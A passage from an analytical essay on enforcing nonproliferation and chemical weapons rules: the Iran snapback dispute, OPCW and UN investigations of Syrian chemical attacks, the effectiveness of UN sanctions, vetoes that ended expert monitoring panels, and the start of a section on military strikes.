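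The wording of the resolution supports the E3's position. Paragraph 10 merely "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures, and paragraph 11 requires only a notice of what the complaining state believes. The JCPOA does call for a complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust the dispute process, and in 2015 Russia's ambassador praised its "reliable filters". But five years of meetings and failed negotiations seem enough to satisfy this, even if nobody formally ended the process.

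Russia's second reason is that a state in breach cannot enforce the agreement against others. It argues that the E3 had complied with American sanctions and had kept restrictions of their own that the deal required them to lift in October 2023. This conduct is hard to reconcile with the E3's assertion that they had "consistently upheld" their commitments. Russia's argument also resembles the one the E3 used against the United States in 2020. Unlike the E3, however, the United States had left the deal altogether, and Resolution 2231 does not require the complaining state to have kept its own commitments.

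China and Russia add that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the matter off the Council's agenda. Their argument depends entirely on the first dispute, because under paragraph 9 the resolution does not expire if the sanctions have already returned.

Neither government based its case on the nuclear facts. China's representative acknowledged that Iran had scaled back its compliance and said American pressure had left Iran no choice. Only Iran denied that there had been any breach.

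### What an automatic penalty still needs

The negotiators gave nobody the authority to decide whether a snapback notice was valid. In practice the UN Secretariat decided by either rebuilding the sanctions machinery or leaving it alone, and both times it acted in line with most of the Council. An American notice that thirteen members rejected had almost no effect, while a European one that nine supported formally restored the UN sanctions. Snapback was meant to work without agreement, but it still needed most governments to accept that the state invoking it was entitled to do so. A future agreement could name a court or an arbitrator to rule on a notice's validity within the thirty days, though a permanent member might ignore that ruling too.

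By 2025 the threat of snapback had also become much weaker. Washington had restored its own oil and banking sanctions in 2018, while Iran was complying with the deal, and these cost Iran far more than the UN measures could. That left Iran with less reason to comply, as the embargo had done with Iraq in the 1990s. Snapback also restored all the UN sanctions at once, which made it ill suited to small breaches, and the E3 had to use it by that autumn or let it expire.

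The harder limit was that governments have to apply the sanctions. An arms embargo on Iran depends above all on Russia and China, since Western states would not sell it weapons anyway. The United States has accused Russia of sending Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in violation of Resolution 1929, according to an editorial from the American government broadcaster VOA. Russia gave up a missile sale to Iran under the same resolution in 2010, but has since become less willing to apply it.

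Snapback also revived the panel of experts, which Resolution 1929 had created for one year and the Council had then renewed annually. The revived panel still needed renewal, and Russia and China vetoed it in September 2026 (Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The negotiators could have prevented this in 2015 by giving the panel a mandate that lasted until the Council voted to end it, although China and Russia had already kept the panel empty by refusing to agree on its members.

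## Syria's chemical weapons: proof, vetoes and the search for ways around them

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around Damascus. The American government estimated that more than 1,400 people died. Syria was in the third year of a civil war and had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations and reached the sites within days. They reported "clear and convincing evidence" that surface-to-surface rockets had carried the sarin, according to Al-Bab's *Quick guide to chemical weapons investigations in Syria*. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

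President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line", and he now prepared air strikes. The British parliament voted narrowly against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for its approval in a vote he looked likely to lose. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical arsenal instead. Five days later Syria joined the Convention, and the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed in Geneva that its weapons should be eliminated by mid-2014. Euronews' *OPCW reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) attributes Syria's decision to join to Russian and American pressure and the threat of strikes.

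On 27 September the Security Council, which had done nothing about Syria's secret reactor two years earlier, unanimously adopted Resolution 2118. The Council made the disarmament plan binding and found that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened international peace. It promised to "impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria broke its obligations or anyone in the country used chemical weapons.

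That promise had no automatic effect. Western governments had wanted a resolution under Chapter VII from the start, but Russia insisted that any penalty should require another vote. The Council's 2017 promise of further sanctions on North Korea failed because it also depended on another vote. Snapback was designed to prevent this problem in Iran's case.

### What Syria declared and what it kept

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Much of the declared stock consisted of ingredients, because Syrian forces mixed their sarin shortly before using it. Syria missed several deadlines, but the last of the declared chemicals left the port of Latakia in June 2014. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States destroyed the rest by January 2016. Removing the chemicals during a civil war was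 a considerable achievement. Air strikes could not have accounted for the material in the same way.

Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was false. From 2014 a team of OPCW specialists compared it with documents, interviews and samples, and raised 26 issues. Syria had resolved seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved "large quantities of potentially undeclared and/or unverified" agents and munitions. Syria said it had never used one plant to make weapons, but inspectors found in 2020 that nerve agent had been produced or put into munitions there. The OPCW Secretariat also had information about more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared.

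Chlorine was a separate problem because it is an ordinary industrial chemical. A country does not have to declare stocks it keeps for peaceful purposes, but the Convention forbids using chlorine as a weapon. From 2014, investigators received repeated reports of helicopters dropping chlorine on opposition towns.

### The joint investigation

In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place, but not who was responsible. On 7 August 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2235, which created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to identify those responsible.

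The JIM first investigated nine attacks from 2014 and 2015. By October 2016 it had attributed three chlorine attacks, at Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas, to Syrian government forces, and a sulfur mustard attack at Marea to the Islamic State group (ISIL). It found the evidence insufficient in the other five cases, which counts against the accusation that it blamed Damascus whenever it could.

The Council's own investigators had found that the government was using chemical weapons, which met the condition in Resolution 2118. Britain, France and the United States drafted sanctions on 21 Syrian people and organisations, along with a ban on supplying helicopters to the government. Russia and China vetoed the draft on 28 February 2017. Russia called the evidence unconvincing and said that sanctions would harm the peace talks in Geneva.

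Five weeks later, on 4 April, a sarin attack killed nearly 100 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, by Human Rights Watch's count (2017). The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later.

### Khan Shaykhun: the evidence and Russia's objections

The United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017) reports that the JIM was "confident" that Syria was responsible, based on several kinds of evidence that agreed. A Syrian aircraft was close to the town between 6.30 and 7.00 a.m., when people began to fall ill. Sarin had come from a crater in a road, and the crater looked like one made by a heavy bomb falling at high speed.

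The chemical evidence was the hardest to dispute. Sarin is made by combining isopropanol, a common alcohol, with a much rarer compound called DF. Syria's process for making DF left particular impurities. Laboratories still had samples of the DF that Syria had surrendered during its partial disarmament in 2014, and they found the same impurities in those samples and in the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. The JIM concluded that the sarin most likely came from Syria's original stockpile.

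Russia raised technical objections, some of them serious:

- No investigator had visited the town, and many of the samples came through people in opposition territory. The OPCW's director-general had ruled out a visit because of the danger, as OPCW (2017) explains, and because nobody disputed that sarin or something like it had been used. The Syrian government had supplied materials of its own as evidence.
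- Flight data put the Syrian aircraft no closer than about five kilometres from the town. A weapons expert told the JIM that a bomb could cover that distance, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and course.
- A device on the ground might have made the crater. The JIM's experts could not exclude this completely, but thought such a device would have done more damage to its surroundings.
- Hospital records showed 57 patients arriving before the attack supposedly happened. The JIM had published this discrepancy itself. It did not find out whether the cause was careless record-keeping or staging, and it judged that the anomaly did not outweigh the other evidence.

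The investigators also visited the Syrian airbase in October 2017 without taking samples, which Russia reasonably criticised. A defence lawyer could have used all these gaps. But it is much more likely that the government was responsible than that somebody staged the attack, which would have required sarin made from the government's own ingredients, a convincing bomb crater and a Syrian aircraft passing at the right moment.

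Russia's conduct over the JIM's renewal also suggests that better evidence would not have changed its vote. On 24 October, two days before the report came out, it vetoed a one-year extension on the grounds that the Council should read the report first. Once the report was out, Russia offered to extend the mandate only if the investigators reopened their findings on Khan Shaykhun. On 16 November it vetoed an American draft to extend the JIM for a year. Russia's own text, which Bolivia put forward, then won only four votes. The next day Russia vetoed a Japanese proposal to extend the JIM for 30 days while members negotiated, and the mandate expired.

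| Date | What the draft would have done | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2017 | Imposed sanctions for chemical attacks | 9–3–3 | Russia, China |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemned the Khan Shaykhun attack and demanded flight logs | 10–2–3 | Russia |
| 24 October 2017 | Extended the JIM for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Extended the JIM for a year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
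| 17 November 2017 | Extended the JIM for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 10 April 2018 | Created a new body to attribute attacks | 12–2–1 | Russia |

Each draft had the nine votes it needed and failed only because of the veto. China joined Russia in vetoing the draft on sanctions but abstained on the other five. The last vote followed a chlorine attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018. After the attack, the United States, Britain and France launched missiles at Syrian sites.

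### The OPCW takes over attribution

No state has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 Britain, which had recently accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury, led a call for a special session of the Conference of the parties. The Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria where the JIM had not reached a conclusion.

Russia argued that the Convention gives the Secretariat no such power and that only the Security Council could grant it. The treaty does not mention attribution by name, but its rules for investigating alleged use require inspectors to report anything that might help identify where the weapons came from, and Article VIII makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance. The Conference's decision follows that wording closely, so Russia's objection is fairly weak.

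The Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) started work in June 2019. It looks for "reasonable grounds" to believe that a particular party carried out an attack, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. It cannot establish criminal guilt, nor can it make a final finding of non-compliance, which is up to the OPCW's member governments (OPCW, 2026). For its latest report, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements.

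| Report | Attack | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017: sarin twice, and chlorine on a hospital | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018: chlorine, 12 people affected | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018: chlorine, 43 people killed | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015: sulfur mustard | ISIL |
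| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016: chlorine, at least 35 people injured | Syrian air force |

A passage from the first report, quoted by Al-Bab (2020), names the brigade, aircraft type, airbase and bomb model involved in the sarin attack of 30 March.

Douma was the most disputed case. Russia and Syria said that rescuers had staged the scene, and a leaked assessment by an OPCW engineer concluded that someone had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand. The IIT tested several theories that Russia supported but could substantiate none of them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Syria and Russia had refused to cooperate with the investigation. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's director-general, said it was "up to the international community to take action".

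Together the JIM and the IIT attributed thirteen attacks, ten to the government and three to ISIL. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, counts 222 chemical attacks (SNHR, 2026). The JIM and the IIT chose cases partly by how much reliable evidence was available, so the thirteen do not show how the remaining attacks divide between the government and ISIL.

### The suspension of Syria's rights

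The OPCW could now also use its limited powers to punish Syria. On 9 July 2020, three months after the first IIT report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The decision needed 28 votes and passed with 29 in favour, 3 against and 9 abstentions.

Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021, four years after the attacks on Ltamenah, the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights. Newsday describes the penalty as the first of its kind. Fadel Abdulghany, the director of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, lists the effects in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. Syria could no longer vote in the Conference or the Executive Council, stand for election to the Council or hold office in either. It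 could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its obligations.

### Evidence for the courts

Syria is not a member of the International Criminal Court, so the court needed a referral from the Security Council. Russia and China had also vetoed that, in May 2014, although the other thirteen members supported it. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted by 105 to 15 with 52 abstentions to create the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM). The IIIM collects and preserves evidence of crimes in Syria and prepares case files for future trials, but it has no prosecutors or judges of its own and depends on courts that are willing to use its work. The IIT must pass its information to the IIIM.

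Some national courts can try serious international crimes committed abroad. Survivors and Syrian lawyers filed complaints in Germany in 2020, and in France and Sweden in 2021, about chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2023 French judges issued arrest warrants for President Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and two other officials over the attacks of August 2013. France's highest court cancelled the warrant for the president in July 2025 because he had been a serving head of state when the judges issued it. French judges issued a new one days later because he was no longer in office, but he was living in Russia.

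Courts had more success against suppliers. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies of exporting isopropanol and other chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The convictions did not show that the shipments ended up in weapons, because the case was about licensing and isopropanol has many ordinary uses.

### What changed before Assad fell

None of these measures made Assad's government disclose its remaining weapons. It completed none of the three steps demanded in 2020 and never let the IIT into the country. The suspension did not isolate Syria diplomatically either, since the Arab League readmitted it in May 2023. No court had convicted anyone of carrying out a chemical attack by the time rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024.

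The attacks became much rarer, and the OPCW has not attributed any attack after Douma to anyone. Western missile strikes may explain this, but Assad's forces had also recaptured the last opposition areas around Damascus by May 2018 and had less need of weapons that frightened people out of their shelters. The IIT had not yet started work when the attacks declined, so fear of its findings can explain at most why they did not resume.

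The investigations were more useful as preparation for later action. They preserved evidence that might otherwise have disappeared and kept Syria's false declaration on the agenda for a decade. If governments had accepted the declaration in 2014, inspectors would have had little reason to ask the next government about what it left out. These were real benefits, but they did not protect the people attacked in Ltamenah and Saraqib.

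### Inspectors return

The new authorities reversed Assad's policy. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, inspectors began visiting sites the next month, and the authorities handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. The inspectors found chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites in the coastal and central regions. On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, an ingredient for nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites.

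The Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). Syria had not met the conditions set in 2021, because 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The previous November, the Conference had made restoration possible anyway by letting the Council take "any progress made" into account, and said that the decision set no precedent. The suspension was meant to change Syria's behaviour, and it had changed, so insisting on every condition would have penalised a government that was cooperating. The same flexibility would be harder to defend for a government that had itself committed the violations.

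In August 2026 OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, announced this to the Security Council on 3 September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs and the rockets still awaiting destruction were empty. The American representative said the munitions included M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets, similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and in the Ghouta. On 26 November the Syrian state news agency reported that workers had also destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

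Russia welcomed the return of Syria's rights, but at the September meeting it still rejected the OPCW's power to attribute attacks. Its representative said there was no clear evidence linking the new finds to the old government, since armed groups had held much of the country during the war. Investigators found that ISIL used sulfur mustard, but neither ISIL nor the rebels had an air force, so aerial bombs are poor evidence for Russia's theory.

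Roberts observed in 2001 that few violators had returned to compliance without a change of regime, and Syria fits that pattern. The work has not been simple under the new government, however. Inspectors had to leave for some weeks in March 2026 because of the war with Iran, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before Syria could account for them. According to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff 2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect ever to have a "100-percent accurate declaration", partly because Israeli air strikes hit chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall.

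## Sanctions after the vote: how well they work and how their monitors were shut down

The Security Council never agreed to punish Syria for its chemical attacks, but it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. A sanctions resolution lists what governments must stop selling, buying or financing. Its effect depends on how many governments obey and whether anyone can identify those that do not.

### Who applies UN sanctions

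A government turns a resolution into national law by adding goods to its export-control lists, ordering banks to freeze the accounts of listed people and telling customs officers which cargo to stop. Western governments often add wider sanctions of their own, and companies then have to work out which rules apply to them. Sabatini and Isard (2025), writing for the London think tank Chatham House, say that difficulty coordinating across countries and departments affects how well sanctions work.

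Since 1994 the Council has imposed only "targeted" sanctions, unlike its earlier embargo on Iraq. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) defines these as measures that single out targets, such as particular people or sectors, instead of hitting a whole country. The term is broad enough to cover both a travel ban on one general and the bans on coal, textiles and seafood that took away most of North Korea's legal exports.

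The Council creates a committee of all fifteen of its members for each set of sanctions. The committee keeps the list of people and companies whose assets governments must freeze, grants exemptions and receives reports of violations. It works by consensus, so any member can block a decision without casting a public veto. In January 2022 the United States proposed adding five North Koreans to the list after a series of missile tests, but China and Russia put the request on hold.

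A panel of experts investigates suspected sanctions violations. The North Korea panel had eight members, including specialists in finance, shipping and missiles. They examined seized goods, tracked ships on satellite images, wrote to governments and companies, and reported to the committee twice a year. The Council urged all states to help them, but the experts could not compel anyone to answer.

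### How often sanctions work

The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and officials that began work in 2009, produced the most detailed study of UN sanctions. They divided the sanctions into 56 episodes, periods in which the aims, targets and context stayed the same, and recorded more than 280 variables for each. They judged each episode against three purposes. Coercion means getting the target to do what the Security Council demands. Constraint means denying the target money, goods or knowledge, so that a forbidden activity becomes slower or more expensive. Signalling means marking the target's conduct as a breach of an international rule, partly as a warning to other governments that might copy it.

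The Targeted Sanctions Consortium published its first results in *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012). *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, gives the consortium's later figures, which are lower.

| Purpose | Effective, preliminary figure (2012) | Effective, later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Constrain | 42 per cent | 27 per cent |
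| Signal | 43 per cent | 27 per cent |

The researchers had warned that their first analysis was preliminary and that such a database contains thousands of "semi-subjective judgments". The fall of about fifteen points in two of the rows shows how much those judgements matter, but the order of the purposes did not change. UN sanctions rarely make a government give in, and they are nearly three times as likely to constrain it. In an older database of almost 200 cases at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, sanctions achieved their goals about one time in three, but single governments imposed many of those sanctions.

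The consortium could not isolate the effect of the UN sanctions. Diplomats were negotiating in more than 90 per cent of the episodes, military force was used in 55 per cent, and regional or national sanctions accompanied the UN's in 82 per cent. Its results also provide little evidence about arms control in particular. Only about 11 per cent of the episodes, or roughly six, concerned nuclear programmes, all in Iran or North Korea. Most of the rest concerned civil wars, terrorism and coups, and the study excluded Iraq.

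Sanctions also had unintended effects. Corruption and crime increased in 62 per cent of the episodes, and authoritarian rule grew stronger in 53 per cent.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk list conditions that make sanctions more likely to succeed. In the Peterson data, the success rate approaches half when trade between the two sides exceeds 10 per cent of the target's economy. The United States had almost no trade with North Korea to cut off, so the effect of sanctions depended on China. Speed seems to matter too, since about 40 per cent of the successes came in the first year, while more than 60 per cent of the failures had lasted over three years. Part of that pattern arises because governments lift sanctions that have worked and keep those that have not. But targets also adapt over time, as Iraq did through smuggling.

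The consortium found that arms embargoes were among the least effective measures when the Council used them alone. Penalties on third parties that helped the target were rare but seemed highly effective. This fits the Iranian case, in which the American threat to foreign banks hurt Iran more than any Council measure, though it did not stop enrichment. Biersteker, Tourinho and Eckert (2016), in *The effectiveness of United Nations targeted sanctions*, call it a common assumption that more economic pain brings more political gain.

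### Governments that never start

All these success rates leave out governments that gave up a forbidden activity before being punished. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that nuclear sanctions work mostly by deterring such governments. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made American penalties for nuclear programmes much more likely. Governments that relied on the United States for trade, aid or protection had a lot to lose, so they did not start. Those that still tried to build a bomb were mostly isolated governments over which Washington had little influence, and sanctions against them usually failed.

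Any government that starts a programme has already judged the bomb to be worth the penalty it expects. Imposing the penalty gives it no new reason to stop, unless the penalty turns out to be heavier or more certain than it had assumed. Suppose 30 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 25. If sanctions are then imposed on the other five and stop one, the imposed sanctions have a success rate of 20 per cent, although the policy as a whole has stopped 26 of the 30.

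Miller later expanded the argument into a book, *Stopping the Bomb*. In a review of the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann takes from it the figure that American sanctions stopped a nuclear programme that had already begun in 3 of 22 cases, or 14 per cent. Among the exceptions, South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and had not expected sanctions. Iraq and Iran, which at least partly backed down, may have expected penalties from the United States alone and then faced them from many countries.

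Nobody can observe a decision not to start a nuclear programme, so Miller infers it from data on countries from 1950 to 2000. He finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the threat of sanctions was credible. But the NPT came into force in 1970, and the main exporting countries began to coordinate limits on nuclear sales in the mid-1970s, so these changes could also have contributed. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which states had joined the treaty, but Fuhrmann points out that this does not capture any effect the treaty had on all states, whether or not they joined. States that depend on the United States also often have American military protection, which gives them less need for a bomb.

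The historian Jayita Sarkar, another of the reviewers, doubts that the threat of sanctions was as consistent as Miller's argument requires. Washington gave Pakistan military aid during the Soviet war in Afghanistan despite its nuclear programme, and President Carter issued waivers so that India could keep receiving reactor fuel. A government watching could reasonably have concluded that a useful ally would escape punishment. Miller's conclusion that the threat deterred some governments is convincing, and the cases of South Korea and Taiwan support it, but it is much less certain how many governments were deterred.

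If he is right, a history of known violators makes enforcement look weaker than it is. But most of the hidden successes involved American partners, so they are poor evidence that threatening sanctions would restrain a country that does not depend on the United States.

Miller considered rewards less effective than sanctions, citing France and Pakistan, which ignored American offers. One reviewer, the Vanderbilt University political scientist Andrew Coe, countered that both countries expected the benefits whether or not they stopped, so the offers gave them no reason to stop. On that view, a reward can work if the other side believes it will come only after compliance and will last.

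Miller made a similar point about sanctions in *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A threat deters a government only if the government believes it can escape punishment by complying. He argued that the United States had undermined that belief in Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Muammar Qaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, and eight years later Washington backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow him. The campaign was a response to Qaddafi's attacks on his own people, not to any nuclear violation, but other governments could still conclude that disarming had left him exposed. Miller's remedies include involving Congress in each deal, so that the next president is less likely to abandon it, and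 delivering relief quickly.

### Russia ends the North Korea panel

Russia could not repeal the sanctions on North Korea, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed the repeal. But the panel of experts had a mandate that ran for about a year at a time, so a single permanent member could end it by voting against renewal. Russia had shut down the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria in the same way in 2017.

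On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to extend the North Korea panel, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. The panel's mandate expired on 30 April. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026), Russia said that the panel was no longer doing its job, and that the sanctions had failed to achieve their aims and were a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans. Russia also wanted the Council to review the whole sanctions regime every year. China supported the idea of a review.

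Russia's veto left every sanction on North Korea in force but removed the people who checked whether governments were obeying them. The complaint that sanctions had failed was fair, since North Korea had carried out five nuclear tests under them, but that was a reason to change the sanctions. If an annual review had meant that the sanctions needed renewing each year, Russia could have ended them with a veto too.

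Russia also had a more immediate interest in ending the panel's work. Since the autumn of 2023 it had been receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, in breach of an embargo it had voted for, and the panel had started to investigate. Several Council members linked the veto to these purchases. In April 2024, after the veto but before their mandate expired, three of the panel's experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. According to press accounts, they found that it was a North Korean Hwasong-11 ballistic missile.

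Two years later, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, Young, told the Council that North Korea had launched about 80 ballistic missiles since the veto (*Russia’s veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*). This does not show that the veto encouraged the launches, because North Korea had also fired dozens in 2022 alone, when the panel was at work. The loss of information is clearer. Roberts noted in 2001 that governments could avoid acting on a violation by disputing the evidence, and in this case Russia, a permanent member, stopped the UN from collecting it.

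### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. Its first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), covers January 2024 to April 2025. The team accuses North Korea of sending Russia as many as 9 million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 200 vehicles and heavy guns, and of deploying over 11,000 troops. It says that Russia in return supplied air-defence equipment and far more refined oil than the Council's yearly cap allows, and that Russian feedback from the battlefield helped North Korea improve its missiles' guidance.

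The evidence is uneven. The team attributes most of the quantities to "an MSMT participating state" without naming the country or explaining its method. The Open Source Centre, a British organisation that works from public information, estimated that 4.2 to 5.8 million shells and rockets arrived between August 2023 and March 2025, a longer period than the team's figure covers. Part of the gap may come from the types of ammunition each counted. By March 2026 the centre put the total since mid-2023 at 8 to 11 million, according to Security Council Report.

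The basic accusation does not depend on these estimates. Conflict Armament Research, another British group, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean characters on components. One part was marked 113, which may stand for 2024 in North Korea's calendar and so suggests that the missile was fired within months of being made. In April 2025 both North Korea and Russia acknowledged the troop deployment.

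The team's second report, dated 22 October 2025, covered cybercrime and North Koreans who take remote technology jobs abroad. O'Kane (2026), in *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, relays a US update from January that North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months after the report, bringing the 2025 total to more than $2 billion. That is at least five times the annual cap of about $400 million that the Council placed in 2016 on North Korea's coal exports, then its main source of foreign earnings. Customs officers cannot intercept stolen cryptocurrency at a port, so catching it depends on exchanges and the governments that regulate them.

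### The Iran committee

After snapback restored the sanctions on Iran in September 2025, the committee and panel that had overseen them should have returned. China and Russia maintain that the sanctions no longer exist, and they treated the committee and panel as defunct too. Nichols reports that the Council, which had to appoint the panel's experts by consensus, failed for a year to agree on any. On 10 September 2026, the day after the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Council, the two countries again rejected the committee's legitimacy and in effect blocked its work, according to Kossaify (2026), *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

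A week later the Council voted on extending the panel's mandate. Eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Russia and China had lost the support of Pakistan, which had voted with them a year earlier to keep the sanctions lifted, but this did not change the result.

The veto changed little in practice because the restored panel had never had any members. The consensus rule had already kept it from operating, without a public vote. Russia repeated its position from the dispute over snapback and, unlike in the North Korean case, did not have to argue that the panel was doing its job badly.

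### A UN panel and a volunteer coalition compared

| | UN panel on North Korea | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A Security Council resolution | A joint statement by eleven governments |
| Membership | Eight experts, including Russian and Chinese nationals | The participating governments |
| Main sources | Replies from states and companies, visits by invitation, seized goods, public information | The participants' own information, international organisations, independent researchers |
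| Power to compel answers | None | None |
| Official destination of its findings | The sanctions committee and the Council | None; it publishes them |
| Can a permanent member close it? | Yes, by vetoing renewal | No |

The UN panel's main advantage was that a government in Africa or South-East Asia could answer its letters, or let its experts inspect a detained ship, without seeming to side with the United States. The eleven states in the coalition can make the same requests, but they are the United States and its allies or close partners, and Russia and China can dismiss their reports as propaganda. The coalition's advantage is its independence from the countries it investigates. In 2018 the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, accused Russia of pressing the UN panel to change a report that described Russian violations. No member of the coalition has a reason to protect Russia, though members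 may be slower to investigate one another.

The UN panel could recommend names for the blacklist, and if the committee agreed, every UN member had to freeze the assets of those named. The coalition can only supply evidence for its members' own sanctions, which bind nobody else. This difference in legal force became smaller once Russia was among the violators, because the committee would not have agreed on any name that mattered to Moscow. The panel's reports would still have been more useful than the coalition's against middlemen in third countries, whose governments might have acted on a UN finding.

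The coalition also works more slowly. The UN panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, while the coalition had produced two by April 2026. Its steering committee first met in February 2026.

Before the September vote, an American envoy said that Washington would consult partners on strengthening the sanctions on Iran. A coalition to monitor those sanctions, modelled on the North Korean one, would start from a weaker position. Russia and China want to ease the sanctions on North Korea but do not claim that they have lapsed, so the eleven states are monitoring rules that everyone accepts are in force. A coalition on Iran would first have a dispute with Russia and China over whether the sanctions were in force at all.

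## Military strikes as enforcement

The Security Council has never expressly authorised an attack to enforce a nuclear or chemical weapons treaty. Governments have nevertheless bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran over suspected violations. They decided for themselves whether a state had broken its obligations and what should happen to it, although the treaties leave such decisions to inspectors, the IAEA Board and the Council. Bombing can destroy a plant overnight, which sanctions cannot do, but it can also make it much harder to find out what remains.

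### Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad. The project was under IAEA safeguards, and the reactor did not yet contain fuel. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and that an attack after it started up would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 but imposed no penalty on Israel.

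What inspectors found in Iraq after 1991 weakened the claim, made for years, that the Osirak raid proved a single air strike could stop a nuclear programme. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to conclude that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. Another political scientist, Dan Reiter, estimated in 2005 that Iraq's nuclear effort grew after the raid from 400 scientists and a budget of $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

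Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam wanted a bomb long before 1981. Hal Brands and David Palkki found in captured Iraqi records that he was already discussing in the late 1970s how a bomb would help Arab states fight Israel. The raid also closed off the plutonium route, and Iraq had not completed the slower, harder route of enriching uranium when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the new route took longer. The raid probably delayed Iraq's earliest possible bomb but also made Iraq try harder to build one, out of the inspectors' sight. The programme ended only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

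The bombs also missed the fuel, about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that France had already delivered for the project. Iraq planned to turn this and other material into a bomb in 1990.

### Syria's reactor, 2007

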